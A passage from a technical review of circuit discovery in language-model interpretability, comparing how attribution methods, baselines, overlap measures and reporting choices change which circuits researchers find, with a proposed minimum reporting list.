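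|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median instead of sum | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Mean baseline | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Mean per position as baseline | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| EAP instead of EAP-IG | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Blended activations | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Clean and corrupted runs only | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| Bootstrap samples | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

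In most of these cases, changing how the gradients are calculated alters the circuit more than changing the baseline or replacing the sum with the median. Using the median changes the circuit no more than a new bootstrap sample typically does. Llama-Instruct is less stable on the other two tasks. There, the median gives an index of at most 0.13 on Greater-Than and 0.18 on IOI, compared with bootstrap averages of 0.33 and 0.34.

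The 0.02 in the table is misleading because it reflects a difference in circuit size. For the base Llama model on IOI, the search that used only the clean and corrupted runs needed 448 edges to find a complete path. The resulting circuit contains all seven edges of the standard one, but the index is only 7/448.

### How much overlap would chance produce?

Two circuits of *a* and *b* edges drawn at random from a network with *N* edges share *ab*/*N* edges on average. Llama-3.2-1B has 386,713 edges, counted the same way as GPT-2's, so two random circuits of 25 edges each would share about 0.002 edges. The lowest index in the table of seven settings, 0.071, is still far above chance. It comes from two circuits of six and nine edges that share one edge, which would happen in about one in 7,000 random pairs of those sizes.

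However, circuits can easily overlap more than random sets of edges would, because attribution methods keep choosing from a small part of the network. Méloux and colleagues varied the prompts, scoring method, aggregation, baseline and pruning together in GPT-2 small and obtained 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. The reported frequencies imply that the circuits had at least 56 edges on average. Two random circuits of 56 edges would share about 0.1 edges if drawn from the whole network, but about seven if drawn from those 464, which corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.06.

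Overlap above either level doesn't show that two circuits capture the same mechanism, because they might share edges that rank highly on many tasks. One possible example is the most common edge, from the MLP in layer 10 to the logits, which appeared in 92 percent of the circuits.

### Stable circuits can be poor circuits

In another test on GPT-2 small, the team replaced the corrupted prompts with noise. They added noise in a fixed direction to the embeddings of the relevant words and searched for circuits at nine strengths, from 0.01 to 5. As the noise increased, circuit error generally rose and the circuits overlapped less. Above a strength of 0.5, the circuits became more alike again but performed poorly.

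Variability relative to the average peaked at a strength of about 0.2, where circuit error was still fairly low. Méloux and colleagues suggest starting with this strength when testing GPT-2 small, but it could have a very different effect in a model with larger or smaller embeddings.

### Real variation and estimation error

Some variation between samples is real, because an edge can matter more on one prompt than on another. To separate this from estimation error, Méloux and colleagues compared EAP scores with exact patching effects in GPT-2 small. For each edge, they divided the standard deviation across prompts by the absolute value of the mean. This ratio was about 0.5 for exact effects and above 1 for EAP scores.

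The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts. With 100 prompts, it would be about 5 percent of the mean for exact patching and at least 10 percent for EAP, so EAP would need at least four times as many prompts to reach the same relative precision.

Random noise does not explain the whole difference. EAP's scores generally had a lower mean and a lower standard deviation than the exact effects, but the mean fell proportionally more, which raised the ratio of standard deviation to mean. This ratio also becomes very large for any edge whose positive and negative effects nearly cancel, even if every score is exact.

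EAP repeats some errors on every prompt. Using more prompts would not remove these errors, and bootstrap samples don't reveal them, so a method could appear stable because it finds the same wrong circuit in every sample.

### Weighting the gradients correctly

Wu, Tonin and Cevher argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that EAP-IG gives its gradients the wrong weights. EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted to the clean prompt in equal steps and averages the gradients. But an internal activation may change much more in some steps than in others. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), multiplies each gradient by the change in the activation during that step.

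For one number *a* in an edge's activation, the two scores are

$$I_{\text{IG}} = \frac{a^K-a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a},
\qquad
I_{\text{cond}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,(a^{k+1}-a^k).$$

Here *M* is the task metric, $x^0$ is the corrupted input, $x^K$ is the clean input, and the other $x^k$ are blends of the two. The superscript on *a* gives the step. An edge's score is the sum over all the numbers in its activation. The two formulas agree if the activation changes by the same amount in every step.

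An example from the paper shows how they can rank edges differently. Suppose the input moves through three equal stages.

| | Change in activation at each stage | Gradient at each stage | True effect | EAP-IG score | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge 1 | 1/3, 1, 1/3 | 1, 0, 1 | 2/3 | 10/9 | 2/3 |
| Edge 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For edge 1, EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 5/3 by the average gradient of 2/3. The score therefore includes the large change in the second stage, even though that change doesn't affect the metric. EAP-IG ranks edge 1 first, but edge 2 matters more. The paper gives the scores as 10/3 and 3 because it omits a factor of one third from both, which doesn't change their order.

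Wu and colleagues prove that conductance ranks edges by the size of their patching effects if the metric is a sum of separate contributions, one from each edge. In that case, adding up gradient times change along the whole path gives the total change in an edge's contribution, which is exactly its patching effect. The proof assumes infinitely small steps and doesn't guarantee the right order when edges interact, as they do in a transformer.

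To test stability, the team drew four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. They used four models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B, and the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. They searched for circuits separately for each template, so differences between templates could not affect the results. CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more. The team reports the sizes of the gains only in graphs.

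CEAP improved faithfulness for nearly all agreement templates in GPT-2 XL, but the results for IOI and Greater-Than were inconclusive. Wu and colleagues point out that once the edges outside a circuit have corrupted values, activations no longer follow the path used to compute the scores. They also used 200 steps for both methods, while Hanna and colleagues used five for EAP-IG, so the test does not show whether CEAP is more stable than EAP-IG with only five steps.

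### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep the original gradient estimate and add a correction for how the gradient changes. If patching changes a component's activation from *a* to *a* + δ, the exact effect and the corrected estimate are

$$\Delta = M(a+\delta)-M(a),
\qquad
\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \nabla M(a)^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\delta.$$

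The first term of the estimate is ordinary attribution patching. In the second, *H* is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the metric curves. A second backward pass gives *Hδ* directly, so researchers don't need to compute the whole matrix.

Suppose the metric is $a - a^2/4$ and patching changes *a* from 0 to 1. The gradient at 0 is 1, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 1. The second derivative is −1/2, so the correction subtracts 1/4 and gives the exact effect, 0.75, because the curvature is constant. When the curvature changes, the corrected estimate can overshoot, so Zhang and Wang also divide the patch into smaller steps and correct each one. Their bound on the remaining error shrinks with the square of the number of steps.

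The table gives the error for the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. Its last column uses integrated gradients on one attention head at a time.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
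| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not tested |

The correction works very well for IOI in GPT-2 and Llama, but it removes only a small part of the error on factual recall. In Pythia-410M, the one-step version more than doubles the error on IOI.

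More accurate scores sometimes change which heads researchers find. On Greater-Than in GPT-2, the five-step correction raised the overlap between the estimated and exact top five heads from 70 to 83 percent. On IOI, attribution patching found 19 of the top 20 heads. It missed head 4.11, which ranked seventh by exact effect but 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved that head to 12th and found all 20.

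Most of the curvature came from the network after the patched component. Correcting only for the curvature of a neuron's own activation function gave errors above 750 percent, worse than no correction. To find estimates that need correcting, Zhang and Wang use the ratio of the second-order term to the original estimate, both in absolute value. In Pythia-410M, flagging components with a ratio above 0.3 caught 89 percent of the estimates with errors above 50 percent. But it flagged 40 percent of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

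These tests also show why a difference between EAP and EAP-IG is not only estimation error. Exact patching changes one component while the others start from their clean values. EAP-IG moves the whole input from corrupted to clean, so all components change together and their interactions affect the scores. Even with exact gradients, EAP-IG would not always match the effect of patching one edge.

### Learning from a few exact measurements

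Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patch a small number of components exactly and use the errors they find to correct the other estimates. If $g_i$ is the gradient estimate for component *i* and $\Delta_i$ is its exact effect, the new score is

$$\hat\Delta_i =
\begin{cases}
\Delta_i & \text{if component } i \text{ was measured},\\
g_i+c & \text{otherwise.}
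\end{cases}$$

For a single prompt, *c* is the median error, $\Delta_i-g_i$, in a sample that includes components with both small and large estimates. In each tested layer of Gemma-2-9B, the team measured 256 of 14,336 neurons. They used 64 measurements for this sample and the other 192 for the neurons with the largest estimates.

Using a sample to correct the estimates lowered the average error by 17 percent on IOI, 20 percent on agreement and 26 percent on factual recall, compared with spending the same computing time only on the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative, because calculating the correction from the largest estimates alone nearly doubled the average error on IOI. Both main methods almost always found the ten most important neurons, so the more accurate scores made little difference at the top of the ranking.

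The team used a different correction for averages over many prompts. They made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 groups of prompts, calculated the mean error for each measured head, and added it to that head's average score on 100 new groups. This lowered the error of the average scores by 75 to 79 percent on factual recall in two Qwen models, but raised it by 52 percent on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. The measurements favoured prompts on which a head had a large estimate, so the measured errors may not have been typical. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the head's true average error and is less than twice its size.

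Averaging did not make the original errors cancel. Across heads, the sum of the signed errors was 81 to 96 percent as large as the sum of their absolute values, so most of the total error had the same sign. Errors with the same sign can change a magnitude ranking even when they leave the signed ranking unchanged. For example, if two heads have estimated scores of 0.28 and −0.30, and both estimates are 0.05 too low, the correct scores are 0.33 and −0.25. The correction leaves the first head ahead by signed score but moves it from second to first by magnitude.

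The October results also raise the possibility that the fast version of Zhang and Wang's earlier curvature correction corrects for the wrong quantity. It computes corrections for all components from one Hessian-vector product, which includes interactions between components. Those interactions don't belong in the effect of patching one component alone. For IOI in Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that the combined size of a head's interactions was typically about six times its own curvature among 32 heads, and 77 times among 1,152. The earlier paper also reports the compute needed to correct heads separately, so it is unclear which of its results this would affect.

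### What exact scores could not settle

Even if researchers had the exact effect of patching every edge on an unlimited number of prompts, with no gradient or sampling error, they would still have to choose a baseline, because each baseline defines a different effect. They would also have to decide whether harmful edges belong in the circuit, whether to remove the signs before or after averaging, and how many edges to keep. Exact scores for single edges would still miss pairs of edges that can replace each other.

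None of these studies repeated the comparison of seven settings with exact scores. With 100 prompts, this would take about 3.2 million patched runs of GPT-2 small for each baseline. Comparing the circuits found with exact scores across settings would measure the effect of researchers' choices. The effect of the gradient approximation could be measured by comparing each of these circuits with the one found from estimated scores under the same settings.

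## Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Two circuits for the same task can share few edges for at least three reasons. One of the circuits may be wrong. The model may have redundant routes to the answer, and each circuit may contain a different one. Or the researchers may have used different settings, so the circuits are answers to different questions. Researchers can tell these cases apart by testing both circuits on new prompts under the same settings and by removing each circuit from the full model.

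| Explanation | Each circuit tested alone, same settings | One circuit removed from the full model |
|---|---|---|
| One circuit is wrong | Only the correct one works | The model fails only without the correct one |
| Redundant routes | Both work | The model still does the task by the other route |
| Different questions | Each may work only under the settings used to find it | The result depends on the baseline |

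Real cases can be mixed. For example, if two routes share a few essential edges, removing either circuit breaks the task even though most of the circuits' edges differ.

### Common and rare words

Makou and colleagues used the sequence-copying task described earlier, with prompts of five random words, a target word, ten distractors and the same five words again. They varied only how common the words were. In four conditions, they drew all the words in a prompt from a single frequency band. The fifth condition, a control, mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on three fresh samples per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

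| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from different bands differ only slightly more than repeated circuits from the same band, so most of the variation comes from the extraction. In Pythia 1.4B, only 21 to 27 percent of a band's edges appeared in all three of its circuits. Yet across the five models, circuits were on average about as accurate on prompts from another sample as on prompts from their own.

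The circuits also have more in common than the low indices suggest. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.366 each share 54 percent of their edges with the other. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Removing any one circuit from the model left an accuracy of at most 0.44 percent, which makes a separate second route unlikely. The circuits look more like samples of one mechanism than like different mechanisms, and each seems to include some interchangeable edges.

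Part of the argument is weaker than it appears. Makou and colleagues report that edges found in only one condition help other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as their own band. But the reported gains equal the whole difference between the full circuit and the core shared by all conditions, and another analysis in the paper found that single-condition edges add almost nothing. The test therefore most likely added every edge outside the core, including many that other bands' circuits also contain, which makes it less surprising that the added edges help those bands.

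Pythia 1.4B is an exception to the averages. Its circuits found with common words had an accuracy of 72 percent on rarer words, while those found with rarer words had an accuracy of 92 percent on common words. The team attributes this gap to size, since the circuits for rarer words contain more edges, but the two sets of circuits are still not fully interchangeable.

In another test, the team swapped internal states between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94 percent of the time, whether or not the bands matched. But the swaps worked best in late layers at the final word, where the state may already contain the answer. If so, inserting that state would change the output no matter how the model had computed the answer.

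For a more convincing check, the team trained small transformers on a task with two known mechanisms. The first token determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or give an answer memorised in training. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and memorised answers on MLPs. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79 and worked on each other's samples. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21 and were right only 58 percent of the time on the other rule's prompts (chance is 50 percent). The method can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

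### Circuits chosen to be different

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits with little overlap. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. For IOI in GPT-2, they found two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that share only 96, a Jaccard index of 0.04. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit always gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

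Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains several mechanisms, all active in normal operation. The removal test does not support the idea that these mechanisms are fully separate. Removing the first circuit leaves 93 percent of the second circuit's edges in place, but the model then picks the right name only 46 percent of the time. The low accuracy is partly a result of the search, which favours circuits whose removal breaks the task. Still, the second circuit can't be an independent backup if it fails without the first.

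The 20 circuits from repeated searches share only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appear in at least one of them, but those 11 alone reach over 90 percent accuracy. Three of the 11 form a single path from the token embeddings through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the logits, and these three alone reach 86.7 percent.

Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which lower the right answer's logit in the full model. Its role here probably comes from the zero baseline. With its query and key inputs set to zero, the head should attend equally to every word. It would then suppress "John", which occurs twice, more than "Mary", which occurs once. If so, the three-edge circuit gets the right answer by a calculation that the full model does not use, a possibility that accuracy alone can't rule out.

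Chen and colleagues also searched for circuits without these three edges. They found none that exceeded 80 percent accuracy on the whole task, but they did find working circuits when they treated the two name orders as separate tasks. The core is therefore not always necessary, although a single circuit for both name orders seems to need it.

### When more data cannot decide

More prompts reduce sampling noise, including the bootstrap variation described earlier, and can show that a circuit fails. They can't help choose between incompatible circuits that pass the same test on every possible input. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call this non-identifiability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They count two explanations as incompatible if both simplify the same behaviour in the same way but describe different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

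They demonstrated the problem in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough to check every circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, the team found an average of about 536 consistent ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates. For example, a circuit could check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are, or check separately for each of the two cases where the inputs differ. Since XOR has only four possible inputs, no further data could reduce the number of explanations.

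Instability and non-identifiability can occur separately. A method that always returned the same one of the 85 circuits would be stable, but that circuit would still not be the only valid one. Agreement between repeated runs therefore doesn't show that a circuit is unique.

Circuits can differ partly because the test they have to pass is too weak. Chen and colleagues ran a pruning method on IOI several times from different starting points. When the circuit only had to predict the right name, the lowest Jaccard index between two runs was 0.06. When it had to match the model's probabilities for all possible next words, the lowest index was 0.34.

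### The same neurons under different baselines

Different baselines can lead to opposite conclusions about the same neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons that affect how a small Qwen model answers multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting their activations to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27 percent. Replacing them with activations from other capital questions had almost no effect, because these neurons' activations are nearly the same for every question. The model relies on these neurons, but there is no evidence that they carry information about a particular city. Depending on the baseline, a circuit could therefore be right to include them or to leave them out.

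Yavuz also tested two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. Giving 12 selected neurons the activations they have on the first-step question often changed the model's answer to the intermediate one, from "Paris" to "France". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. The full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases across three models, and in 17 of these, two subsets that shared no neurons could each make the same change.

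Simple addition could explain much of this apparent redundancy. If each of 12 neurons reduces the right answer's lead by 1 and the lead is 5, any six are enough to change the answer. The group then splits into two halves that are each sufficient, even if no neuron duplicates another. In these models, the effects added up approximately, and separate sufficient subsets were more common when the lead was small (13 of 15 cases) than when it was large (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the dividing line between small and large leads after seeing some of the results, so this comparison is exploratory.

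### Shared heads and shared edges

Researchers often compare circuits by the attention heads and MLPs they contain. This usually gives higher overlap than comparing edges, but the overlap may reflect components used in every task. In Li and Subramani's results, circuits compared this way differed more between scoring methods than between tasks. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. For the same task, the index was 0.23 between circuits found with EAP-IG and with RelP, which replaces the gradient with another backward signal.

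One reason is that EAP-IG circuits contain many MLPs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. Components are consistent within a task but not specific to it, since removing a task's own components lowered its accuracy by about as much as removing another task's. Single neurons vary from prompt to prompt but are more task-specific. Removing a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy by 29.4 percentage points more than removing another task's neurons.

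Comparing components can also hide missing connections, because two circuits can contain the same heads while only one has the edges those heads need to perform the task. Makou and colleagues tested the edges shared by all five conditions, first alone and then with every other outgoing edge of the same components. Adding those edges raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model.

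### When overlap depends on ties

Some overlap comes from the comparison procedure itself. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compares a normal model with one in which 75 percent of the weights are zero. Both were trained to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Because these are different models, their mechanisms may also differ.

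Sheng and Fu extracted three kinds of circuit: a small one that preserves the prediction, a broader one that includes the surrounding connections, and one chosen to keep the loss below a limit. For each circuit, they listed the ten attention heads with the most selected connections. The lists for the two models had an average Jaccard index of 0.666 on proofs both models solved. But many heads were tied, and the code broke ties by choosing the lowest-numbered heads. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the index fell to 0.028, although the circuits had not changed. The study's July 2026 abstract had still described the set of selected heads as stable.

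When the team also compared groups of similar connections, the index was 0.163, close to the 0.155 they got by drawing groups at random according to their scores. High values can be just as uninformative. Repeated extractions from a single model gave 0.78 to 0.80, but random sets of the same size gave up to 0.77. An index of 0.2 in one comparison can therefore be much further above chance than an index of 0.8 in another.

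Some results did not depend on how the team represented the circuits. They ranked models from three kinds of earlier training by circuit size, and the ranking was the same whether they treated each head's query and key as one part or two. However, two circuits of the same size can share no edges.

### Weighted overlap and standing in

To avoid counting essential and trivial edges equally, Hanna and colleagues suggest a measure that takes each edge's score into account, which would require researchers to publish the scores. They propose a weighted edit distance, but a weighted version of the Jaccard index is simpler:

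$$J_w = \frac{\sum_e \min(a_e, b_e)}{\sum_e \max(a_e, b_e)}.$$

Here $a_e$ and $b_e$ are the magnitudes of edge *e*'s scores in the two circuits, with zero for an edge that a circuit does not contain. Suppose two circuits share one edge with a score of 8, and each has three other edges with scores of 1. The ordinary index is 1/7, or 0.14, while the weighted index is 8/14, or 0.57. A weighted index would give more weight to the core that Chen and colleagues' circuits share. But it depends on every choice behind the scores, including the baseline and how researchers average over prompts, and it works only if the scores are on a common scale.

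A more direct test is whether one circuit can replace the other. Hanna and colleagues ran circuits for different tasks on each other's prompts. Faithfulness on the other task correlated strongly with overlap (0.86 for shared heads and MLPs, 0.83 for shared edges). Much of this correlation comes from pairs of circuits with almost no overlap, which fail on each other's tasks, and nearly identical pairs, which succeed.

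Moderate overlap was much less informative about whether circuits would work on each other's tasks. The circuits for naming a country from its capital and for the word-category task described earlier had an overlap index of 0.58 for heads and MLPs. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit reached only 0.20 on the category task. The circuits for two variants of Greater-Than had a similar overlap, 0.64, yet each worked well on the other's prompts. A symmetric measure of overlap cannot show that one circuit works on another's task but not the reverse.

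The test also favours large circuits. The category circuit was much larger than the others and had moderate faithfulness on several unrelated tasks. The complete model would pass on every task, so passing is weak evidence of a shared mechanism unless the circuits are small and similar in size. Two circuits can also have the same average accuracy but fail on different prompts. Makou and colleagues checked for this. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78 to 93 percent of prompts, and the rate was no higher for pairs from the same band.

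### Is it harmless if circuits differ but work equally well?

Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation need not be unique if it only has to predict a model's behaviour or help people control it. Researchers who want a small circuit that predicts the model's answers on similar prompts can therefore use any circuit that does so. This argument holds only for the prompts and interventions they have tested. Wang and colleagues' simpler IOI circuit, for example, nearly matched the model until they removed further heads from both.

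Differences between circuits can also affect task performance. Sheng and Fu compared circuits for individual rules with circuits for proofs that combine several rules. In the sparse model, they removed the parts that appeared only in the circuits for combined proofs. Accuracy on the five kinds of combined proof fell from at least 97.5 percent to between 29.5 and 94 percent. Accuracy on single rules stayed above 99 percent, so a comparison limited to single rules would have missed what these parts do.

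Editing a model requires more than a circuit that works, because the edit changes the full model. Chen and colleagues removed core edges from GPT-2 and left everything else in place. Removing any one of the three core edges left accuracy on IOI at 99.8 percent or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 percent. An editor who cut one edge might wrongly conclude that the edge was irrelevant or that the edit had disabled the behaviour. The result needs replication because the drop is surprisingly large. Once head 10.7 no longer writes directly to the logits, cutting its input from the first MLP can affect the output only through the few components after it.

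Edits can also damage other abilities. Li and Subramani removed the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. This usually hurt other tasks at least as much as the intended one. The exception was removing addition's components, which cut accuracy on addition by 95 percent and on the other tasks by an average of 25 percent. Neurons are more specific targets, but an edit to the neurons that matter on some prompts may miss those that matter on others.

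A monitor has to recognise the behaviour whenever it occurs, so a monitor on one route may miss it on prompts where the model uses another. A monitor may also fail on a component that appears in every circuit. Franco and colleagues found that head 9.9 in GPT-2 receives different signals depending on which name comes first, so a monitor trained on the signals from one name order could fail on the other.

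## What must a study report for its circuit to be comparable with another?

Méloux and colleagues want every circuit study to report how stable its circuit is. They recommend repeating the search on at least 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, then reporting the average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits and the variability of the circuit error. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8. Only one of the eight combinations of model and task in their own bootstrap tests meets this threshold, subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, for which they found a circuit with a single edge.

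They also ask researchers to justify their settings, to test how much other settings change the circuit, and to vary the intervention. With noise, this means repeating the search at several noise strengths. Matched prompts have no strength to vary, but researchers can compare different corruptions, such as replacing one name or all three in IOI. A circuit that changes with the corruption may still be reliable, because each corruption removes different information.

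*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case where two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour. A third study later found that both were partly right but that their methods made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues don't want to set detailed rules themselves, but one of their examples is a reporting standard under which researchers would publish their interventions, thresholds, datasets and code in a structured form, so that an auditor could recompute the results. Biologists have had a similar standard since 2001, called MIAME, which lists the minimum information to report about a microarray experiment.

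Lan and colleagues also built a simple tool in which a language model checks a written explanation of a circuit against ten criteria. In a demonstration on IOI, the explanation met eight of them. It failed the two that require repeating the search with different random seeds and checking how ties affect pruning. But none of the criteria covers the sign rule, the order of averaging or the baseline, so an explanation could meet all ten and still leave out the choices that determine which circuit researchers find.

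No standard is generally accepted yet. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the field's standards as still evolving and cites several recent calls for claims that others can reproduce and falsify.

### Rerunning the code

Publishing code helps, but it doesn't replace a written description. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI agent that reruns the code of interpretability studies and compares the results with the written account. In a test on 30 studies, more than 90 percent failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80 percent failed at least one check of coherence, such as whether the conclusions match the results.

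AI agents produced 20 of the 30 studies, so these figures are not failure rates for published research. The checks are also strict. A study fails a check if it fails in any of three runs, and even needlessly repeated code or an error that the next block of code fixes can count as a failure.

One AI-written study reported a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, but an agent that reran the study got 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. The agent found the discrepancy because it followed the written instructions and used the whole dataset. Rerunning the original code would have repeated the undisclosed choice and produced the same result.

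Another AI-written study gave no reason for the size of its circuit, and removing that circuit had 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. One human-written study lacked the code for two of its reported experiments, and another included a notebook that would not open.

### What shared tools already settle

Researchers who use the same benchmark or toolkit share many settings automatically. The MIB benchmark, for example, fixes the prompts, the ten circuit sizes, the baseline for testing, and which of its two metrics is used with signed scores and which with magnitudes. Circuits submitted to it are comparable in these respects.

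CircuitKIT, the library by Seth and colleagues, recommends EAP-IG and uses the logit difference as its default metric. It saves each result in a standard record that contains the model, the task, the method, its settings and a score for each component. Other researchers can then try a different cut-off without repeating the search. They can't change the order of averaging, because the record doesn't include each component's score on each prompt.

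Users may not think to report some of the library's defaults because they never chose them. For MLPs, a "neuron" is by default one dimension of the layer's output, but another setting makes it one of the layer's hidden units. The library also drops prompt pairs whose lengths don't match, which removed 69 of 334 pairs in the test on refusing harmful requests.

A stated cut-off can be ambiguous. At a "sparsity" of 0.3, Seth and colleagues kept 371 of 528 components in Llama-3.2-1B, or 70 percent. But the printed summary of a GPT-2 run lists a circuit size of 46, about 30 percent of that model's 156 heads and MLPs. The 46 could be the number of components the library removed, or the run could have used a different setting. Reporting "kept 110 of 156 components" would prevent this confusion.

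### What recent papers state

The table compares five papers from 2025 and 2026. It is an illustrative sample, too small to show how common each omission is.

| Paper | Sign rule | When the sign goes | Cut-off | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Signed, magnitude and a mixture | After averaging | MIB's circuit sizes | Corrupted prompt |
| *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* | Magnitude | After averaging | Same size for every prompt | Corrupted prompt |
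| *Induction Meets Biology* | Magnitude | Implied: after averaging | Faithfulness above 85 percent | Matched sequence with substituted amino acids |
| Méloux and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Corrupted prompt, mean, or mean per position |
| Seth and colleagues | Not in the main text | Not in the main text | 70 percent of components kept | Corrupted prompt for scoring; corrupted prompt and zero for testing |

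All five papers describe their baselines, but only the first two make the order of averaging clear. Méloux and colleagues say they used the default settings of the EAP-IG library unless otherwise stated. They don't mention the selection rule described earlier, a greedy search that ranks edges by magnitude and starts with 30 of them.

Their paper also uses two conflicting sign conventions. It defines an edge's score as the metric after patching minus the metric before, so an edge that raises the logit difference gets a negative score. But it then describes EAP as multiplying the gradient of the metric by the clean activation minus the corrupted one, which gives the same edge a positive score. Like the slip in auto_circuit's documentation, this conflict affects only signed rankings.

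A stated rule can also be wrong. As described earlier, the formula Makou and colleagues give for deleting edges doesn't fit their results. Readers need both the description and the code to notice such a mismatch.

### A minimum list

Eight pieces of information would let another team rebuild a circuit or work out why their own differs. The second column gives them for one example, the 20-edge IOI circuit that Méloux and colleagues found in GPT-2 small with EAP-IG.

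| What to report | What the paper gives for this circuit |
|---|---|
| Task metric, and whether a positive score means that an edge helps | Logit difference; two conflicting sign conventions |
| Estimator and its settings | EAP-IG on blended inputs; number of blends not given |
| What the researchers add up (dimensions, positions, prompts), and when they remove the sign | "Sum"; order not given |
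| Source of the prompts, templates and sample size | IOI prompts; templates and number not given |
| Baseline for scoring and for testing | Corrupted prompts; no separate baseline given for testing |
| Selection rule and final size | 20 edges; rule not given |
| Stability | Average Jaccard index of 0.67 over 100 bootstrap samples |
| Signed score of every edge on every prompt | None in the paper |

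A study could fill most of the gaps with a sentence each, but it needs to report more about its prompts than the name of the task. When Méloux and colleagues generated new IOI datasets for the same model, the average Jaccard index rose from 0.67 to 0.88, and circuit error fell from 0.11 to 0.03. Another team could easily mistake this difference for an effect of their own method.

Researchers should name both baselines even if they are the same, and give the circuit's faithfulness along with the formula.

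The last item on the list would be the most useful to other researchers. With the signed score of every edge on every prompt, they could:

- rank edges by signed score or by magnitude
- remove the sign before or after averaging, or use the median
- find a separate circuit for each template
- apply a different cut-off
- draw bootstrap samples

Researchers comparing circuits would still have to rerun the model to change the metric, the estimator or the baseline. They would also need separate scores for each token position to study cancellation between positions.

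### Matching the circuit to the claim

The right way to rank edges depends on what the researchers want to claim.

| Claim | Rank edges by | Test |
|---|---|---|
| These edges help the task | Signed mean | How well the circuit does the task |
| These edges affect average performance, for better or worse | Magnitude of the signed mean | How close faithfulness is to 1 |
| These edges matter on some prompts | Mean absolute value or root mean square | How closely the circuit matches the model on each prompt |

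MIB's CPR metric suits the first claim, and its CMD metric suits the second. The third claim needs an additional check, because removing the signs stops estimation errors from cancelling. Researchers could patch the highest-ranked edges exactly on a sample of prompts and report how often each edge helps or hurts.

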